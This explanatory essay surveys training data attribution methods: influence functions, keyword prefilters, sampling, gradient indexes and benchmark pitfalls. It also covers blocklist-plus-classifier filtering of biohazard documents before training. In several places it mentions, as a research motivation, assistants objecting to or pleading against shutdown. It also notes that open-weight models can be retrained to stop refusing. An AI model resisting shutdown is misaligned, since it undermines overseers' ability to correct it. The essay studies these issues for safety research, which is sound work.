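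Machine rewriting is probably the larger source of duplicates in newer models' training data. Spiesberger and colleagues note that their sample of pretraining data contains relatively few rephrased texts, while many developers now rephrase web pages to get more training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, including rewritten mathematics and code.

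Some of this material is based on the benchmarks themselves. Olmo 3's developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Adding the resulting text to a trial run raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. The developers used the training problems, which exist for that purpose, not the test problems. But a program that rewrites web pages will also rewrite any test questions posted there, and if it runs before the contamination check, the check can only compare the new wording with the original questions.

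## Choosing which training documents to test for influence on an output

*Training data attribution* estimates which training documents caused a model's output, whereas a contamination check searches the training data for a known text. When a model does something unexpected, such as pleading not to be shut down, safety researchers want to know whether it is reciting a story from its training data or combining many sources into something new. Attribution takes so much computation that researchers usually test only some of the documents, and their choice of documents limits what they can find.

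### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. This is impractical for millions of documents, so an *influence function* estimates the difference from a single trained model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the technique to language models with 52 billion parameters.

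A model with one parameter, $\theta$, is enough to show where the formula comes from. Suppose training has brought $\theta$ to the lowest point of the average loss, where the slope is zero. Let $h$ be the curvature there, meaning the rate at which the slope changes as $\theta$ moves. Now give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. This adds $\varepsilon L'(z)$ to the slope, and the lowest point moves by the distance $\Delta\theta$ that cancels the addition:

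$$h\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon L'(z) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{L'(z)}{h}$$

Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output. It changes by about $f'\,\Delta\theta$. In a model with many parameters, the slopes become gradients and $h$ becomes the *Hessian* $H$, a table with one curvature for every pair of parameters. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

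$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the output more likely. Without $H^{-1}$, the score would only compare two gradients. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters, since one more document moves them less in directions of high curvature.

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers separately and describes each with much smaller matrices. They fit the approximation once per model, then compute $\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}$ once for each *query*, the output to be explained.

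The remaining term is $\nabla L(z)$, the gradient of the loss on each document tested. Computing it for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars in 2023. A naive search would repeat this computation for each query. Saving the full gradients to disk doesn't help, because reading them back takes longer than recomputing them.

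### Filtering by shared words

The first remedy that Grosse and colleagues tried was a keyword stage. They divided the training data into sequences of 512 tokens, scored each one against the query with a modified BM25, and computed gradients only for the top 10,000. Their score is

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t \in Q}\frac{(k_1+1)\,e(t,D)}{k_1+e(t,D)}\;\text{IDF}(t)$$

where $e(t,D)$ is 1 if the token $t$ occurs in the sequence $D$ and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is therefore also 1 or 0, whatever the value of $k_1$, and the score reduces to the summed rarity weights of the query's tokens that also occur in the sequence. A sequence that repeats a token twenty times gains nothing over one that uses it once. The usual correction for length is missing too, but it would make no difference because all the sequences are equally long.

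Shared words are evidently a useful guide to influence. For each query, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential sequences that this filter found, then estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten at least as influential. For most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million, so the filter did as well while computing one five-hundredth as many gradients.

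Grosse and colleagues warn that if two queries produce different sets of influential documents, the model may have learned the two outputs in different ways, or the keyword filter may have matched different words. They also warn that the filter hides cases in which a model generalises from texts that are abstractly related to the output but share few tokens with it.

The second problem is serious for a study of whether models copy or generalise. If every candidate shares rare words with the output, the most influential candidate will too, and the model may look more like a copier than it is. The estimate of 5 million sequences doesn't remove this concern, because it compares how many influential sequences each search finds, not what kind.

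### Scoring unfiltered text for many queries at once

The other remedy in the same study, *query batching*, drops the filter. A training document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the program can calculate it once and use it for many queries if it keeps all the query gradients in memory. But each query gradient is as large as the model, so storing many of them is difficult.

Grosse and colleagues therefore compress the query gradients. They approximate each layer's gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a matrix of 10,000 by 40,000, this reduces 400 million numbers to 1.6 million. The compression works because a query's gradient is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so a short query's gradient has low rank. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian removes this strict limit on the rank, but in their tests the rank-32 approximation still caused negligible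 error in the scores.

Hundreds of queries then fit in memory. For 100 queries, keyword filtering requires a million gradients (10,000 per query), while scanning 5 million sequences without a filter requires only five times as many. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. They still covered only a fraction of the pretraining data and think they probably missed some sequences more influential than those they report.

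Batching also requires researchers to choose their queries in advance. If the results suggest a new question, they have to compute all the document gradients again.

### Random samples

An unfiltered scan of part of a corpus is a sample, and later studies made the sampling explicit. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for influence on two models from the company Cohere. They took documents from every batch of pretraining so that the sample would resemble the full training data. Memory limited them to about 80 queries, half asking for facts and half for simple mathematical reasoning.

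Random sampling doesn't favor documents that share words with the output, but it easily misses rare documents. If a sample contains one in every 1,000 documents, and the model learned a fact from only 100 documents in the corpus, the chance that the sample includes any of them is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. With 5,000 such documents, the chance is over 99%. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding the broad kinds of text behind a skill, but it will probably miss a handful of documents behind one odd output.

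Ruis and colleagues' main conclusion is that the models' reasoning draws more on documents that demonstrate a method than on documents that contain the answer. They concede that documents containing the answer might be influential but so rare that the sample missed them. They doubt this partly because the sample did contain answers, which had not ranked as influential. A keyword search of part of the sample, with a language model checking the matches, found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions and a full answer for one.

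They expect that this keyword search missed further answers, but that doesn't weaken the argument. A language model had already read the 500 top-ranked documents for each question without any keyword filtering, so the missed answers are probably outside the top 500, and finding them would strengthen the argument. The sample is less reliable for the factual questions, which depend on more specific documents that the sample may include or miss by chance.

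Sampling remains common even with small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on at most 5.6 billion tokens and tested whether influence methods could find the sentences from which the models had learned a grammatical pattern or a fact. They judged that scoring the whole corpus would take too much computation, so they followed Ruis and colleagues and drew 5 million sentences. For grammar, they kept relevant sentences as common in the sample as in the corpus. For facts, they drew a random sample and added every relevant sentence for each fact. This ensures that the sample contains relevant sentences, but it also makes them more common than they were in training, and so probably easier to find. They acknowledge that including the omitted sentences might have changed their results.

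### A compressed index of the whole corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method that computes a gradient for every training passage, without filtering or sampling. TrackStar compresses each gradient with a *random projection*, which multiplies it by fixed random matrices to produce a much shorter list of numbers, and stores the result. Dot products between these lists approximate those between the full gradients, and the approximation improves as the lists get longer.

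Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, a 160-billion-token collection of web text called C4. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. The resulting index takes up 87 terabytes, whereas the full gradients at the same precision would need roughly 10 million terabytes. Building the index still requires running the model over the entire corpus, but only once. Each later query needs only its own gradient and a comparison with the index. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 factual queries, compared with about 80 for Ruis and colleagues. However, an index applies to only one version of a model, so further training makes it out of date.

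This approach reduces precision. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was still rising with the length of the lists when memory ran out. A relevant passage may therefore rank too low, and a reader who looks only at the top ten will miss it, as if a filter had removed it. But because the passage still has a score, the reader can recover it by reading further down the ranking.

### How a small candidate set flatters a method

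Restricting the candidates also affects tests of the attribution methods themselves. A widely used test comes from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They trained a language model on sentences from Wikipedia with labels for the facts that each one states. An attribution method then had to find the sentences that state a given fact. Scoring every sentence was too expensive, and they decided against random projection because a bad result might then be the fault of the compression. Instead, they built a candidate set for each query from four groups:

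- all the sentences that state the fact
- the top 100 results from BM25
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

The first group ensures that the correct sentences are available, and the other three supply about 300 distractors. The main score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over all queries. A method scores 1 if it always ranks a correct sentence first, and 0.25 if the first correct sentence is always fourth.

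Akyürek and colleagues point out that this arrangement gives only an upper bound on an attribution method's score in a full search, because most of the wrong sentences are absent. BM25's score is exact, since its top results are all in the set, so if it beats another method here, it would also win in a full search. On real facts BM25 scored 0.78, and the best of the other methods scored 0.68 even with most of the wrong sentences removed. A gradient method that beats BM25 here, as one did by 1.00 to 0.88 on a set of invented facts, might still lose to it in a full search.

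Scores can differ greatly between the two kinds of test. *TRAK* (2023) introduced another gradient-based method and reported results on the same benchmark. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with about 300 distractors per fact, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, close to the published figure. The score fell to 0.001 when they used TRAK to search all 19.6 million sentences in their version of the data.

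Scores fall in a larger search because the same error rate puts more wrong sentences ahead of the correct one. If a method ranks the correct sentence above 99% of the wrong ones, then among 300 distractors, three rank above it, and the reciprocal rank is 0.25. Among 19.6 million, 196,000 rank above it, and the reciprocal rank is about 0.000005. The method distinguishes the correct sentence from wrong ones equally well in both tests, but it is useless for finding that sentence in the second.

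TrackStar scored 0.365 on the full set, so the size of the search can't fully explain TRAK's collapse. Chang and colleagues attribute it largely to two design details. TRAK applies one of its corrections to each document as a whole, and applying it to each token instead raised the score from 0.001 to 0.122. TRAK also doesn't scale the gradients to equal length, so texts with unusually large gradients can score highly for many unrelated queries. In a basic version of the gradient method, adding that scaling alone raised the score from 0.064 to 0.266. A set of 300 distractors contains few such texts, so the small test couldn't show how much they disrupt a large search.

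### What current tools do by default

Recent software has moved away from keyword filtering. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that computes gradients for whatever data set the user supplies. By default, the library saves the gradients to disk and then returns an exact list of the most influential items for each query. For large stores, users can switch to an approximate search, which is faster but may miss some items an exact search would return. A separate mode scores documents as it processes them and saves only the scores. It needs no compression and little storage, but the user has to fix the queries beforehand.

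*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can also collect gradients while a model is training. A developer who plans ahead could record gradients for every training document without a second pass over the data. The paper's speed tests include models of up to 110 billion parameters, but each run scores only 512 sequences of 512 tokens. The tests therefore show that the library can handle large models, but provide little evidence about how it handles large collections.

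These tools leave the choice of candidates to the user. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, used Bergson but still drew a sample first. Methods that suit large collections also tend to give less accurate scores. Quirke and colleagues measured the accuracy of different methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on different subsets of a data set. They compared the actual changes in its behaviour with the changes that each method had predicted.

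| Method | What it works from | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | several saved stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | one saved model, full gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | one saved model, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Researchers with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing many documents roughly and testing fewer well. They often can't use MAGIC, because it requires running the model's training, and outsiders have only the final version of most published models.

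### What to ask of an attribution report

A reader who learns that certain documents caused a model's behaviour should find out how the researchers chose which documents to test. If they used a keyword filter, shared wording between the documents and the output is weak evidence that the model copies wording. If they took a random sample, the absence of a kind of document from that sample means little unless that kind is common. If they added the correct documents to the candidates, their accuracy figures may be far higher than a search of the full corpus would achieve.

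The number of candidates matters too, because the most influential document among 10,000 may be unremarkable among 100 million.

Which stage of training the candidates come from also matters. Grosse and colleagues tested only pretraining data, as did Ruis and colleagues, although many of the outputs they studied came from models that had also been fine-tuned. Grosse and colleagues caution that their results bear on how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not on why the finished assistant gave that response over another. If an assistant learned to object to being shut down from examples in its fine-tuning data, a search of the pretraining data would not find those examples.

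## Whether documents that share words are the ones that shape the output

A keyword stage suits attribution only if the documents that shaped an output tend to share words with it. Whether they do depends on what a researcher is trying to find. The researcher may want documents that *state* what the model wrote, as a fact-checker might, or documents that *influence* the prediction, meaning the model would have given the output a different probability without them.

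The documents that share words with a model's output are not always the ones that shape it. If a thousand passages state a fact, removing any one of them probably won't change the model's answer. A passage can also push a model towards an answer the passage never mentions. When Chang and colleagues looked for the passages behind the answer "Dutch" to a question about one person's native language, the top result gave only the person's birthplace, Amsterdam.

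### Measuring both on the same corpus

Chang and colleagues compared BM25, an embedding search and their gradient method TrackStar on factual queries, such as which city Cadillac was founded in. Each method searched all of C4, the model's training data. A separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. People checked 200 of its judgments and found about one in eight wrong.

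The researchers measured influence by training the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this separately for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact | Queries with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in probability after one step |
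|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embedding search | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages moved the prediction 2.5 times as much. BM25's mistakes don't explain its smaller effect, because even a perfect search for statements of the fact would have had less effect than TrackStar in a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences. The researchers had labels for the sentences that state each fact, and training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

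The one-step test may give gradient methods an advantage, however, because the effect of one training step depends on the product of the document's gradient and the output's, and gradient methods rank documents by refined versions of that product. The test also measures what a document would add to the finished model rather than what it contributed during training. If the model learned a fact early, passages that state it now have small gradients, and another step on them changes little even if they originally taught the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts, for which TrackStar returned fewer passages that state the fact.

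But calculating the product is not enough to do well on the test. When the researchers removed two of TrackStar's corrections, including the one that scales gradients to equal length, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest, and the probability rose by only 0.04%.

### Retraining without the chosen sentences

A stronger test is to remove the chosen documents and train again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this with 67-million-parameter models trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. At that size, they could calculate the influence of every sentence, without filtering or sampling, and retrain 270 times.

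The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena and five *reference models*, which had the same training data but different random starting parameters. Each test gives a model two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and the model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

For each phenomenon, the researchers first used hand-written rules to set aside the *direct evidence*, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself. From the remaining sentences, they formed three groups of 60,000, each about 2.5% of the corpus:

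- the sentences with the most influence on the model's grammatical choices
- the sentences with the highest BM25 scores against the words of the test sentences
- random sentences that matched the influential ones in length and word frequency

They then removed one group at a time, trained a new model from scratch, and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used in the selection.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every reference model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 group had almost the same effect as removing random sentences, with a median difference of 0.1 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the phenomena.

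| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random group removed | BM25 group removed | Influential group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of "this" or "those" with a noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "Ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| "It's herself who..." | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

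BM25 did clearly better than chance in one case, questions with "ever", where removing its group caused a drop 10.2 points larger than removing the random group did.

The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Their average BM25 score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random group. But for the 11 phenomena that allow a comparison, they contained parts of the relevant grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. For example, one set of sentence pairs tests whether the model can match "themselves" to a subject with a relative clause inside it. An influential sentence for that set was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun but no relative clause.

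Dai and colleagues also ranked all the sentences together, including the direct evidence. Direct evidence made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, and the median was 5.7%. The proportion was much higher near the top of the ranking. For sentences like "There aren't many lights", direct evidence made up 90% of the top 100 but 14.9% of the top 60,000. Someone who reads only the first hundred results could therefore be misled about what the model learned from.

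Grammar is close to the worst case for keyword search. The test sentences contain words such as "Victoria" and "sketch", which have nothing to do with the grammatical rule, and BM25 searched for those words too. The researchers had also removed the direct evidence before running BM25, so it could not select the sentences a keyword search would be most likely to get right.

Some of the largest drops also need careful interpretation. A model that had not learned a rule would score about 50%, but accuracy on two phenomena fell below 7%, so those models chose the ungrammatical sentence nearly every time. Dai and colleagues say that for phenomena the models had not learned well, the removal may simply have changed their preferences about the templates used for the test sentences.

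### Facts with distinctive names

Keyword search does far better when a fact comes with a name that appears almost nowhere else. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CATT from invented facts and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on it. Since the facts exist nowhere else, the model can only have learned them from the benchmark's documents. The documents that state a fact are therefore largely the ones responsible for the model's answer.

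In the main task, each fact is about an invented function that always returns the same value. Up to 50 documents describe each function in different styles, such as a tutorial or a set of software tests. The query is "The output of" followed by the function's name and a number. None of those documents contain that phrase. A second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues by one property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap.

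The *distractor condition* makes the first task harder. For every real document, the researchers added a one-line text that copies the wording of the query and ends with the same value, but names a different function. A method that responds to general resemblance will rank these lines above the real documents.

The scores below are recall. For a fact with 50 documents, for example, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top 50. The table averages over different numbers of documents per fact. "Revised" refers to a change in scoring that the next paragraphs explain.

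| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC, revised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar, revised | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient product, revised | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

The distractors hardly affect BM25 because it gives rarer words more weight. The words of the query's template occur in at least half of the documents, so they get little weight. The function's name occurs in about one document in 100, so its inverse document frequency is about 4.6. BM25 therefore ranks documents mainly by that name, which the distractors don't contain. In the sorting task, the documents for each rule share their property words with the query.

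The gradient methods failed partly because of how they score a document. The standard loss for a token that the model predicts with probability $p$ is $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compared it with the *negative log-odds*, $L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

If the fine-tuned model predicts a function's value with a probability of 0.99, the standard gradient for that token is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. The token that states the fact then contributes almost nothing to the document's score because the model has learned it. Averaging over all the tokens in a document, about 240, also dilutes the few remaining useful ones. The revised scoring uses the log-odds gradient and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

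This complicates the comparison on C4, because TrackStar's weakness at finding passages that state a fact may come partly from how it scores them. A better gradient method might agree with BM25 more often. But the revision didn't fix TrackStar's performance when distractors were present, and no gradient method performed nearly as well as BM25 on the sorting rules.

The benchmark also suits BM25 unusually well because each function has one unique name that every relevant document repeats, whereas a real person may appear under a nickname, a surname or a pronoun. Yu and colleagues call for new tests in which shared words are a less reliable guide.

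Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar advantage for keywords in grammar. They measured the percentage of each method's top ten results that contained a given construction. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", BM25 scored 100% and the best influence method 30%. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best influence method scored 86%, higher than BM25.

The design of their queries explains part of this variation. They ranked each training sentence by how much better it matched the correct test sentence than the incorrect one, so words shared by the two test sentences cancel out. If the two differ only in "himself" and "herself", BM25 searches for just the correct pronoun. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it searches for just the country and returns sentences about France that never mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the query was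 the correct sentence alone.

### Removing the documents that state real facts

The two targets also differ with real facts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples from Wikipedia. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Of the training examples, 11,522 stated one of these facts. The researchers then used each method to choose the same number of examples to remove, and fine-tuned the original model again without them.

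| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 |
| Plain gradient product's choices | 8% | 7 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choices, revised scoring | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example that stated one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose lowered it three to five times as much, even though far fewer of them stated one of the facts. A keyword search that is almost perfect at finding statements of a fact can therefore still miss most of what the model's answer depends on.

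Some of the influential examples seem to teach the model how to answer a type of question. Removing EK-FAC's revised choices also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts with the same relation, such as where other people were born, compared with 2.4 points for BM25's choices. The original model may have learned many of the facts from its earlier training on web text and needed the examples mainly to learn what kind of answer to give.

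Two gradient-based methods, TRAK and the plain gradient product, did no better than BM25 when used with their published scoring. These figures are rough because they depend on 50 facts, and the BM25 result comes from only three retraining runs.

A larger removal by Sindlinger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a city and its country, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that the training data supported, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The effect on individual facts was probably larger than these totals suggest, because the removal also improved accuracy on some questions. For example, a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the wrong country.

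### Tests with less word overlap

Other researchers have changed the test documents so that shared words help less. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that BM25 scored well on earlier fact-tracing benchmarks because the correct documents closely resembled the queries. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and tested three models that had learned the altered facts.

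BM25's top 50 results contained 24 to 31% of the supporting documents, depending on the model. A search by the cosine similarity of gradients found 49 to 63%. The difference was smaller for the first correct result, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.68 to 0.83 for BM25 and 0.84 to 0.97 for the gradient search. BM25 usually placed one supporting document near the top but missed most of the others. That is good enough for a reader who wants a single source, but not for a first stage, because later stages can only use the documents it returns.

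A method that compared the model's internal representations, without using gradients, did as well as the gradient search on the largest of the three models. The plain gradient product found only 23% of the documents for that model, fewer than BM25. So this benchmark shows a weakness of keyword search, but it doesn't show that gradients are needed to overcome it.

Surface features can also mislead gradient methods. Another *DATE-LM* task tested how well these methods find unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set. Their accuracy fell sharply when the set also contained polite refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour.

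*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses the FakeWiki benchmark, which contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, reworded versions that keep the facts, and *anti-documents* that keep the subject and much of the wording but lack the answers. The researchers trained nine models on this material and asked them short questions about it. The search then had to find an article that supported the model's answer.

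The comparison covered 11 standard search methods, but not BM25. Its word-overlap method was MinHash, which estimates what share of their word sequences two texts have in common. For the two largest models, MinHash found a correct article in its top ten at most 0.1% of the time, while ten articles drawn at random from 3,537 would include a particular one about 0.3% of the time. MinHash was the wrong tool for this task because an answer of a few words and a whole article can have only a tiny share of their sequences in common, even if the article contains every word of the answer. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well BM25 would do.

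FakeWiki is more informative about searching by meaning. For plainly worded questions, the best standard method for each model, always one that used embeddings, found a correct article in its top ten 55.7% of the time on average. When Li and colleagues rewrote the questions to approach the subject indirectly, this fell to 12.0%. They also trained a ranking model for the benchmark, using the anti-documents as examples of wrong answers. It reached 77.2% on the plain questions but only 17.7% on the indirect ones. Replacing keywords with embeddings therefore doesn't solve the problem when neither the prompt nor the answer reveals much about the subject.

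### What influential texts have in common with the output

Influential texts often share words with the output, but not always enough for a keyword search to rank them highly. In the C4 experiment, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. For a question about where the Ethiopian athlete Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and seems to have guessed it from the association between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia.

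Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern in their Wikipedia models. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of its two halves, and 19% mentioned both. Some mentioned neither and contributed only a phrase such as "capital of".

This kind of guessing matters most when the model is wrong. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 incorrect answers and found that only 7.1% of the top passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were not really errors; for example, the model called the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. An investigator who searches for the source of a false claim by its wording may find nothing, because the model assembled it from partial associations.

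Older studies had already found influence between texts with few words in common. Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most influential sequences for their smallest model often shared short strings of words with the output, while those for larger models were more often related by theme. They also translated some English queries into Korean and Turkish. English training texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. BM25 would give most of these English texts a score of zero against the translated queries.

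The same study found that influence fell almost to zero when a training text contained the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives both versions the same score, which would be too high for the reversed one.

Ruis and colleagues (2024) extend this to reasoning. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one arithmetic question tended to influence its answers to other questions of the same type, even though the numbers were different. The questions shared a method of solution, so searching for the particular numbers would be a poor way to find these documents. The answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 30 to 55% of factual questions, depending on the model, but seldom for reasoning questions.

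Model size may affect facts differently. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer. This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' results, because a passage can state a fact in unfamiliar words. But the finding means that model size alone doesn't determine whether a keyword stage will work.

### Which searches can start from keywords

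A keyword stage is reasonably safe for finding where the training data states something, if the statement contains a rare name, number or phrase. BM25 beat every gradient method at this on C4, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The main risk is missing documents that use another name for the same thing, and the *DATE-LM* results suggest that this risk is serious for anyone who needs all the sources.

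When a fact is expressed in common words, relevant documents may rank too low for the keyword stage to pass them on. That stage may pass on 10,000 results, so it has a better chance of including them than most of the tests above, which examine only the top 10 to 50. Even so, a search about Cadillac and Detroit ranks passages that mention both names above those that mention only Detroit. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of passages, those that mention only Detroit could easily be too numerous to fit in the 10,000.

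A keyword stage is unsafe for explaining why a model behaves as it does. It can miss the sources of grammar, reasoning and mistaken answers, and influence from texts in another language. It is probably also unsafe for studying the behaviours that most concern safety researchers, such as an assistant's objections to being shut down, because a model could learn these from stories and arguments that use different words. Nobody has run a retraining test on that kind of behaviour at the scale of a modern assistant. The retraining experiments here used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the C4 experiment, whose model had 8 billion, used only the one-step test.

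Researchers who have already used a keyword stage don't need to discard everything they found. If a reliable influence calculation scores a candidate document highly, that document probably did affect the output, though a document the keyword stage rejected may have affected it more.

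## Removing hazardous or unwanted documents before training

Some developers delete documents on certain subjects, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, so that a language model never learns those subjects. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes more data and effort. Developers also filter out insults and pornography, and one research group has removed writing about AI.

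When a keyword prefilter looks for documents to delete before training, every document it doesn't select goes into the training data unread. In an ordinary search, a document the prefilter misses is only missing from the results.

### A blocklist in front of a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full public account of such a filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with more science. They wanted the models to do badly on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. The benchmark's creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology.

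The terms in the blocklist came from 15,231 of the hazardous-topic papers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text, then assessed each term separately and kept those relevant to biological risk. The researchers also required that hazardous-topic papers account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences, a threshold they chose on a separate validation set. The final list has 6,178 terms.

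A program searches every document for these terms and sends any document with fewer than two straight into the training data. This rule passed 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents (about 375 million) and 90.64% of the mid-training documents. The rest can go to ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in pieces and rejects a document if any piece scores above a threshold.

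The string search takes very little computation, so how much it saves depends on how much the classifier would need to process every document. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that all the filtering, including preparing the classifier's training data, took 0.83% of the computation used to train one model. Running the classifier on the flagged documents accounts for about 0.25 percentage points of that. At the same computation per document, running it on everything would have taken about 3%, or less if the flagged documents are longer than average. Judged by computation alone, the project could have done without a blocklist.

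The filtering run used 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. If the classifier took up most of the filtering time, running it on every document at the same speed could have taken longer than training the model. The time saved by keyword prefiltering matters less to a developer with a faster classifier or a much larger model, because training time rises with the model's size and classification time doesn't.

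### How the filtered models scored

The researchers tried the blocklist alone, which deletes every document with two or more of its terms, and the blocklist followed by the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice column excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the next column, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, without ever showing it the options together. Guessing gives 25% in both columns.

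| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| blocklist | blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| blocklist | blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

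Every filter lowered the hazard scores, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options weren't shown. Adding the classifier made little difference. With filtering applied throughout, the average score over the two formats was 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.5% with both stages, so the models seem to have learned little that the questions test from the documents the classifier returned to the training data.

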